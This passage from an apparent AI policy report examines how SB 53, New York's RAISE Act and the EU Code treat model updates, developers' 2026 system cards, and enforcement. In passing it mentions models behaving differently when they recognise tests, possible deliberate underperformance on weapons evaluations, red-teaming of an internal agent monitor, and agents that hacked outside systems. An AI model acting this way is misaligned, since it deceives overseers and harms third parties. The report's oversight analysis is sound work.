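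xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. In it, the company said that it complied with the law and planned to "continuously review and adjust" the document. A newer version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June. The statute requires the framework to cover both plans for revising it and, separately, a test for modified models.

The evidence for Google, Meta and Microsoft is less direct. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies. It found commitments on when or how often to test models in nine of them, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in xAI's policy at the time. A company that doesn't retest a model is unlikely to notice that it has changed, but a company can promise regular tests without specifying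 which results would require a new public report. METR also published its comparison before SB 53 took effect, so it does not show how these companies now decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

Vague wording is common in these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which made it hard to predict what they would do or tell whether they had kept their promises. The study also called it "legally unclear" what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. A definition of "substantially modified" that relied on phrases like "as appropriate" would be very hard to enforce.

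### Four updates to one model

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, releases a new model after completing all its tests. Larkfield has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer under both state laws. The model scores 48 out of 100 on a cyberattack benchmark with safeguards off. Larkfield's alarm level is 60, with a safety margin of eight points, so its Model Report lists a score above 52 as a condition under which its justification would no longer hold.

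Larkfield first changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to make its answers friendlier. The score stays at 48. The Model Report still contains the old prompt, but Measure 7.6 does not require an update for that alone, because the justification still holds. The change would also be hard to call a substantial modification under the state laws. These conclusions could change if the new prompt dropped an instruction to refuse hacking requests or told the model how to use a new tool. A few lines of text could then materially change the model's behaviour, and the Code would require Larkfield to reassess the model before release.

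Next, a post-training update raises the score to 55, which clearly requires an updated Model Report because it is above 52. Larkfield must complete the full assessment before releasing the update. It cannot treat the new version as similarly safe with regard to cyberattacks, because a seven-point rise exceeds a negligible margin of error and is hard to call minor when it covers more than half the distance to the alarm level. Larkfield therefore needs external evaluators for that risk again, or a justification for having none. In California, the result depends on Larkfield's framework. If the framework counts a five-point rise as substantial, Larkfield must publish a new transparency report. If it requires a ten-point rise, or a "material change in risk profile", Larkfield can argue that a model still below the alarm level needs no report.

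Larkfield then offers a smaller, cheaper version that scores 40. If it pre-trained this version separately, the Commission's guidelines treat it as a new model that needs its own assessment and Model Report, provided it is powerful enough to come under these rules. Larkfield may cover both models in one report if readers could not understand one assessment without the other. The position is less clear if Larkfield made the smaller version by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason why it is hard to say what counts as a single model, but their broad approach suggests that both versions are the same model.

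A score of 40 would help Larkfield show that the smaller version is similarly safe on cyberattacks, but the version must also do no worse on the other relevant benchmarks for that risk. It also must not have a known weakness, such as safeguards that are easier to bypass. Larkfield would need separate comparisons for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

The state laws might not cover the smaller version. If Larkfield trained it separately with less than 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier model. The statutes do not mention distillation, but if it counts as a "material modification" of the large model, the large model's training compute counts too, and the smaller version is over the threshold. Even if the smaller version is covered, Larkfield would still have to decide whether it was new, substantially modified or neither.

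Finally, Larkfield releases the original model with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) but much more inference compute, so that it can make several attempts at a problem. If the model had a 48% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and its software could recognise a correct solution, three independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time (1 − 0.52^3 ≈ 0.86). The real gain would be smaller, because the model would fail some tasks however often it tried.

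The Code lists increased inference compute as a way for capabilities to change materially, so Larkfield should at least retest the model. If the score exceeds 52, it must complete the full assessment and update the report before release. Larkfield may not need to retest if its original tests already allowed the model this much computing power, since the score of 48 would then also apply to the new product. Under the state laws, Larkfield can plausibly argue that it hasn't modified the model, because the weights are identical. Unless its framework covers such changes, it could release a much more capable product without a new transparency report. It would still have to be careful about describing the old score as a measure of the current product, because both states ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

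### Small updates that add up

Now suppose Larkfield releases five small post-training updates instead of one large one, and each raises the score by 1.5 points. The benchmark has a margin of error of two points, so each gain alone could be noise. After the fifth update, the score is 55.5, which is higher than the score that required a full reassessment after the single large update.

The Code deals with this fairly well, because the test in Measure 7.6 is whether the justification in the current Model Report still holds. A company would therefore naturally compare each version with the one described in the report, not with last month's. Larkfield's third update takes the score to 52.5 and triggers a reassessment. The protection would be weaker if Larkfield had written only that its justification would fail "if cyber capabilities increased significantly", though it would still have to explain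 why a rise from 48 to 55.5 was not material. Lighter-touch tests at fixed dates, the six-month update and the yearly review of the framework give the company further chances to notice the trend.

Larkfield might try to avoid this by calling each version similarly safe to the one before, but Appendix 2.1 makes that hard to hide from the AI Office. A version released under the Code can become the new reference only after it has gone through the full process and the AI Office has received its Model Report. Until then, Larkfield has to keep comparing new versions with the original score of 48. If it completes these steps for each version, the AI Office gets a series of reports showing the rising scores. But Larkfield could go through several rounds without external evaluators, and the six-month update would not apply as long as each version qualified as similarly safe for every risk. The AI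 Office would have to compare the reports itself to see how much the model had changed.

The state laws have no comparable protection. They do not specify whether a developer should compare a modified version with the model in its last transparency report or with the version it replaced. Larkfield would prefer to compare each update with the version it replaced, since none of the five updates would then be substantial. The Attorney General could argue that this would defeat the purpose of the law, because a series of small updates could leave a published report badly out of date without ever requiring a new one. Neither statute requires a new transparency report after a set period, and SB 53's yearly review applies only to the framework.

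A developer could solve the problem by stating in its framework that it will measure every change from the last published report. It would then have to do so, and outsiders with access to the model could check by running the same benchmarks. New York's DFS office could try to impose the same baseline on all large developers by rule, or to require a new report after a fixed number of months.

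## What developers' published reports say about their testing

The system cards and safety reports that developers published in 2026 name the main risk areas they tested, and some disclose that they rely on a conclusion about an earlier model. Several include unfavorable results. They don't show how many other tests a company ran, cancelled or left out. The Model Reports that companies write under the EU's Code go only to the AI Office.

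### Seven reports from April to November 2026

The sample below has seven reports from four companies. The earliest is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Anthropic published reports titled *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI (2026) published a card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. The last is Anthropic's card for its November flagship, Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card section by section in a blog post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

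Fable and Mythos are one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

The entries come from the reports' summaries, contents lists, section headings and change logs, so an area missing from a row may still appear in the body of the report. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

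| Model | Date | Risk areas named | Earlier models, outside testing and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 7 April | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control, malicious use | Methods and results for each area |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 30 June | Alignment, automated AI research | Judged less capable than Anthropic's best models |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | Alignment | Alignment finding refers back to Fable 5 |
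| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Cyberattack, alignment | Published on release day, revised on 22 and 29 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Chemical and biological, AI research, alignment, cyberattack, influence operations | Overall alignment conclusion from an August report; external testing |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | External testing sections for the first three areas |
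| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Released 9 November | Biological, AI autonomy, cyberattack, influence campaigns, alignment | Alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment; METR and the UK AI Security Institute took part |

xAI and Google each name all four risks that the Code makes compulsory.

OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on the same day, 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful use. Larkfield, the invented company, kept this kind of result out of its system card.

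### How much a heading reveals

The name of a risk area can suggest more testing than took place. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared how eight companies test for dangerous capabilities. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, which is good practice. But Anthropic concentrated on biology and, according to the paper, had no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk.

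In the newer Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic gives a single rating for chemical and biological risks. It treats the model as able to help with known weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not with new kinds (CB-2). Readers cannot tell from the rating alone how much of the evidence comes from chemistry. A company that tested only biology would find it hard to defend that choice under the Code, which names chemical weapons, though it could argue that the Code puts all four kinds of weapon in one category.

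A test's conditions matter as much as its subject. xAI offers Grok 4.20 in two modes, one of which uses a single agent, and advertises the model's ability to use several agents together. Several agents might complete a task that a single agent can't, so a reader needs to know which mode produced each score.

Anthropic is fairly open about test conditions in the Opus 5.5 card, which includes unfavorable results. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. To measure skill at covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less safety training and so refuses less. This variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons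 but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

However, the card limits some of its claims to the tests it reports. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 matches or beats two earlier models on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card", and it limits its claim about prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads) in the same way. These claims would be true whatever happened in a test that the card omits. Such wording is sensible when two states ban misleading statements, and there is no sign that Anthropic hid a bad score. But readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic ran other tests.

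In the Fable 5.2 card, Anthropic admits the limits of one of its tests. In this biology exercise, described in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two research scenarios, with 16 people in each. Thirteen people in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed partly to the software and tools around the model.

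Tool problems can limit a team's performance, so the exercise may understate what the model could do without them. Anthropic disclosed this limitation, although the final text of SB 53 doesn't require it to.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, but he complains that the company never explained what higher number would have met it. This is a serious gap, because readers can't check the decision if they know that the graders' estimate was 15 days but not whether 20 or 200 would have met the threshold.

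He disagrees outright about AI research, where Anthropic decided that Fable 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for AI autonomy. A few days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was speeding up R&D inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had pointed out that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. If a doubling is still the test, METR's central estimate is just below the threshold and the top of its range is well above it, so the result depends on how far the company resolves that uncertainty in its own favor.

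### Conclusions that carry over from one model to the next

Anthropic published at least six system cards between June and November 2026. It ran new tests for each model but didn't rewrite its whole argument about risk each time.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic relies on its earlier assessment that Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own). It reasons that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying properties related to this risk. The argument has the same form as the Code's comparison with a safe reference model. It is reasonable if the two models are alike in the ways that matter, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

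Two months later, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment "remains" low, and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had therefore published the main argument before it released the model. The rating changed from "very low" in July to "low" in September. This may not be a downgrade, because the July rating covered one model's alignment and the September rating covered the overall risk of catastrophe. Readers would have to check the August report to find out. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic again presented alignment risk as a change from its previous assessment, using the word "delta" in the heading.

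In these passages Anthropic carries over a conclusion rather than a test score. That is less worrying than copying old results into a new card, because the company still looked for signs that the new model behaves differently. But someone who wants to know why Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 acceptable needs both documents, and the older one can't contain results from tests Anthropic ran after August.

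The models a developer chooses for comparison can change how a new model appears to readers. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its more capable Opus and Mythos models. It also wrote that Sonnet 5's alignment risk was very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. From the first comparison alone, a customer upgrading from the last Sonnet would not learn that the new model was somewhat riskier.

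Rapid releases also make trends easy to miss. Graders estimated that Mythos 5.2 saved 15 working days in the biology exercise, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier. That is an increase of almost 80%, though the exercise was small.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, has also gradually risen. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's figures for its recent models. Anthropic's audit tools examine a model's internal activity during a test, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, a rise of 11 percentage points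 in under four months.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit that finds no problems overstates how well the model will behave in use. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for measuring how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes its behaviour, in either direction. Anthropic acknowledged that the problem affects its confidence in the model's safety, but the card lacks the analysis readers would need to judge how far to discount the other results. SB 53 does not require that analysis.

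### Corrections and additions after release

Some companies revise their reports after release, though neither state law requires them to. OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, 19 days after release, because it had changed some of its alignment evaluations, and it put the model's scores on the new versions in an appendix. These scores make it easier to compare the model with its successor. Without them, if a company changed a test but kept its name, a difference between two models' scores could be due to the change in the test.

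A week later OpenAI added an appendix to the existing card on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. It described dots as built on existing model and agent abilities, so it treated them as a new use of an old model. Whether the appendix was enough in California depends on how OpenAI defines "substantially modified". Under the Code, one can reasonably argue that the model's affordances had changed materially, because an always-on agent has more time and more chances to act than a chatbot that waits for a question.

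The changes to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 look more trivial. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected several figures labeled "Mythos" that should have been labeled "Fable". The labels matter because the two forms of the model have different safeguards, so a mislabeled safety score could lead readers to think a test ran with looser protections than it did. In the same revision, Anthropic changed the effort setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one benchmark from "max" to "high", and credited the Center for AI Safety with a contribution to a virology test. Such credits matter a little more now that SB 53 requires large developers to report on outside evaluators.

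These revisions are dated and public, so a reader can see what changed. If a company replaced the file without saying so, only people who had saved the first version could compare the two.

### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Axios). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, set out the company's approach to Argon's safety. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The fourth model, Gemini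 4 Neon, followed on 18 November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The Argon report runs to more than 90 pages, including about 12 on CBRN weapons, seven on cyberattacks and 15 on manipulation. Google dated it October, after the first partners had received the model. That timing matters under SB 53 only if the partners were doing more than evaluating it, and even then a short model card published the day they received the model would have met the requirement.

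It is unclear how much of the Argon report applies to the later models. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert warned in the same article that Google might stop giving separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google DeepMind now says that its safety reports contain full evaluation results and its model cards contain summaries. If Google still writes one full report per family, the Argon report is the one for Gemini 4, and Carbon and Neon will have only summaries.

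Google would have a weak case for reusing Argon's cyberattack results for Carbon, because *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Long-horizon ability, meaning success at tasks with many steps, also matters for loss of control. Google could more easily reuse parts of the work on CBRN weapons or manipulation, provided it checked whether general gains in ability had carried over to those areas.

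Neon is a closer call. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) stressed the model's lower cost. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Neon one point above Carbon on a general index of ability and about three points above it as a coding agent. These results suggest a modest change in what the model can do, though they don't come from safety tests. Neon also matched Carbon at less than half the cost per task when both ran at high effort. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make about twice as many attempts, which can turn an occasional success into a regular one. A company that compared only the two models' scores on a single try would miss this.

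The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time. At that rate, testing four models one after another would take 80 business days, but the first and last releases were only 35 business days apart, and the announcements of Carbon and Neon were 15 apart. Google must therefore have tested models in parallel, started well before release, reused earlier work or spent less time than the Code's example. Parallel testing is quite plausible for a company of Google's size, and the first three options are all lawful. Readers could learn which of these Google chose only from a statement in each model's own report, not from the release schedule.

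Neon has since replaced Argon in the Gemini app, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* for The Next Web. The 90-page report on Argon therefore describes a model that was the app's main offering for only a few weeks. If Google had written a report that long for each of the four models, few people would have had time to read one before the next appeared. A short, exact list of which results were new and which came from Argon would probably serve readers better.

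### What outside testers did

Google's report on Argon has separate sections on independent external testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, each about a page long. Its capability assessment for loss of control has no section with that heading. A general section on external testing elsewhere in the report might cover loss of control, so outsiders may have tested for it. If none did, Google would have to give the AI Office a justification only under the stricter reading of the Code, which applies the rule on external testers to each risk separately.

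Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 remarks only briefly that external testing of the model's AI research abilities produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own. The remark omits the number of testers, the time they had and the version they used. The headings Mowshowitz lists for Fable 5.2 are more specific. They show that METR reported on the model's capabilities and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed to the alignment chapter.

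Some outside testing never appears in a model's system card because it concerns the company rather than a particular model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reader who judged Anthropic's openness to outsiders only by its system cards would miss such work.

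### Studies that score the developers

A handful of cards is too few to judge how well the industry reports. Three larger comparisons help, but most of their scores are for documents that companies have since replaced.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the written promises of twelve companies. It gives quotations and reasons for its 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

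Companies scored particularly badly on risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to testing, with a median of 17%. Even the combined best practice reached only 39%, the lowest such score among the study's four dimensions. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not listed in advance. This matters for omissions because a company that never planned to look for a danger has not skipped a test for it. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

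The study acknowledges two limits. A company may do more or less than it writes down, and the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have also revised their frameworks since the study, with Google DeepMind publishing its new version in April 2026.

In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute checked what eight developers had disclosed, for one model each, about drawing out the model's full abilities in testing. It based this check on the Code's rule in Appendix 3.2.

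| Model | What the developer disclosed about drawing out full ability |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Extra attempts, tools, better prompts, helpful-only variants |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Extra attempts, tools, helpful-only variants, but not always which test used which method |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Extra attempts, tools, supporting software, better prompts |
| Llama 4 (Meta), Grok-4 (xAI), R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.6 (Z.ai), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Not mentioned |

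The three companies that disclosed their methods gave models different numbers of attempts at each task. Anthropic reported results from five attempts at long virology tasks. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyberattack tests. The number of attempts has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once would be 41% with five attempts, 72% with 12 and over 99% with 50. A reader who didn't know the number of attempts could take these scores as evidence of different abilities, even though they came from the same model.

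Google DeepMind also varied the length of runs in its tests of machine-learning research, using either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so comparing them can show whether a model does better with many short tries or a few long ones. Readers could not make that comparison if the model card gave only the 32-hour total.

"Not mentioned" means that the developer did not disclose a method, but it may still have used one. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, so the appendix does not bind them, and Llama 4 and R1 came out before the Commission published the Code. The result is more concerning for xAI, which signed the safety chapter, though it may have given the AI Office details that it didn't publish.

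The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six subject areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. The index appeared in July, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra, the Gemini 4 models or Fable 5.2. The overall grades also reflect matters other than testing, such as governance and technical research.

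xAI's fall is interesting because its Grok 4.20 card names every risk area that the Code requires. The grade covers much more than that card, but the two results together are a reminder that a complete set of headings earns a company little credit by itself.

Reporting has changed most visibly at Meta and Google. Fortune reported in 2025 that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which experts had criticised as too thin. Meta has since published a dedicated *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its Muse Spark model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. A year later, the Argon report had a section of about 30 pages on loss of control, including AI research and alignment, and a discussion of whether the model might deliberately underperform in weapons tests.

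OpenAI has reported less consistently on smaller updates. In 2025 it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. Publishing one was voluntary at the time. Since January 2026, a developer that wants to omit such a report in California has to show that the model falls outside the statute's definition of a frontier model, or that it is neither new nor substantially modified.

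*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, it adds, a document can be candid and detailed and still amount to a summary of the company's own judgement. Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology threshold in the Fable 5.2 card concerns a missing step of this kind, because Anthropic published the measurement and the conclusion but not the rule that connects them.

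### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders cannot tell from system cards how many tests a company abandoned. The seven reports in the sample also come from companies that publish a good deal, so they are likely to make the industry look better than it is.

Outsiders can learn even less about models that companies use mainly in-house. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which details about these models a developer should disclose or make public. They propose that companies report, among other things, how these models score on misalignment tests and how the companies have tried to break their own safeguards. They also suggest reporting new benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Because details could help competitors or show attackers which safeguards to avoid, they suggest that companies publish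 only summaries and send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted third parties.

The Model Reports required under the Code may already contain much of the information that companies don't publish. Besides test results, they must describe how the company uses the model in its own development work. A company's public card may be much less detailed than its report, or almost as detailed. The AI Office can compare the two and see what the company left out of the card. Everyone else can only compare the card with the company's framework, its earlier cards and any tests they can run themselves.

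## Enforcement in California and New York

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but no such fine had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The law doesn't assign any official to check whether a safety report is complete, so an inquiry into a skipped test would probably have to start with an employee, an accident or an outsider who compared a company's documents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over AI agents that had hacked other organisations' systems, but the suit relied on older laws on business practices and public nuisance. New York's penalties take effect with the rest of the RAISE Act on 1 January 2027.

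### Penalties under SB 53

Under section 22757.15, as the California Legislature enacted it, a large frontier developer may have to pay a penalty if it fails to publish or send a document that meets the law's requirements, makes a misleading statement that the law bans, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

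Larkfield, the invented developer that skipped its promised loss-of-control simulation, might face one penalty for breaching its framework and another if its system card falsely claimed that it had followed the framework, for a combined maximum of $2 million. However, the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If Larkfield released three more models without the simulation, the Attorney General could argue that each release was a new violation, while Larkfield could reply that it had made a single decision to stop running the test.

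These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and one with revenue of $50 billion does so about every 11 minutes. The section also provides only for a payment, so the Attorney General could not use it to make Larkfield run the missing test.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalties in section 22757.15 do not apply to them. A small company that published no report would break the law without facing any penalty stated in the chapter. The Attorney General might still be able to act under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices and which courts let the state use to enforce other statutes. SB 53 also preserves remedies under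 existing law. The company would argue that legislators deliberately spared small developers, and no court has yet decided the point.

### How a skipped test could come to light

OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may review reports from the public. SB 53 doesn't require it to read transparency reports or compare them with frameworks, and legislators dropped the yearly audits that an earlier version of the bill would have required. A skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so OES's reporting system is not designed for someone who suspects that a developer skipped a test. That person could write to the Attorney General, who has general powers to investigate but no duty to respond.

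Larkfield's own staff are most likely to know that the simulation never ran. SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code that apply to small frontier developers as well as large ones. They protect a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who was supposed to run the simulation would clearly qualify. A marketing manager who noticed the gap while editing the system card probably would not, and neither would an outside tester on a contract.

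A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The rules do not mention journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

Because of these two grounds, the wording of Larkfield's framework matters to its staff. If the framework commits Larkfield to a loss-of-control test before every release, the engineer can report a violation without having to show that the model is dangerous. If it commits the company only to "appropriate evaluations", she may have to rely on the danger ground. That would be difficult, because the missing test might have shown whether the danger existed.

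In December, Winshell (2025) criticised the definition of a covered employee in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reporting that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The objection is fair, but the narrow definition matters less when someone reports a legal violation. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report suspected violations. The marketing manager could therefore report a broken promise to test, but she would have much less protection if she reported only that the model seemed dangerous.

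A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates on any investigation to whoever makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

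The public may learn very little from these reports. They are exempt from the state's public records law, although the Attorney General may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated figures on them each year, so readers might learn that several employees had reported violations but not which companies they worked for.

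### Penalties and regulators in New York

The RAISE Act divides enforcement between the Attorney General and the office in DFS. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to meet the reporting duties, ignores its framework or misleads the public about whether it has followed that framework. The office in DFS receives the documents and runs the system day to day. After notice and a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that does not file a current and accurate disclosure statement or pay its share of the office's costs.

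| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the testing and reporting duties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Penalties a regulator can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements and fees |
| Penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general | Yes, for large developers | None in the act |
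| Penalty for smaller developers | None in the chapter | None in the act |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No |

If New York treated Larkfield's false statement as a later violation, the company could face up to $4 million in penalties there, twice the maximum in California. But Davis Polk points out that New York's act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk without providing a penalty for them. If Larkfield wrote that "testing found no sign of dangerous loss-of-control behaviour" without mentioning its framework, it could have to pay up to $1 million in California. In New York, the Attorney General would probably have to use the state's general fraud laws.

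The daily penalty is small, at $365,000 for a full year, but DFS can impose it without going to court. If DFS has the power to ask developers in the disclosure statement about promised tests they did not complete, a developer that left the question blank or answered it falsely could face the daily penalty. Otherwise, the office would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General.

New York's act has no whistleblower rules, so a Larkfield employee there would have to rely on the state's general labor law and would have no right to the internal channel or monthly updates that California requires.

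### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented allegation that a developer broke its framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety rules. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release.

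OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

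The dispute is mainly about safeguards, but it also involves a gap in testing. If OpenAI's reading is right, its duty to add the safeguards depended on an ability it could measure only indirectly. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also describes the model as able to "take on long-running tasks". This description does not settle the matter, since a model can work for a long time under supervision without the kind of autonomy the framework refers to, but it shows why critics wanted a better explanation.

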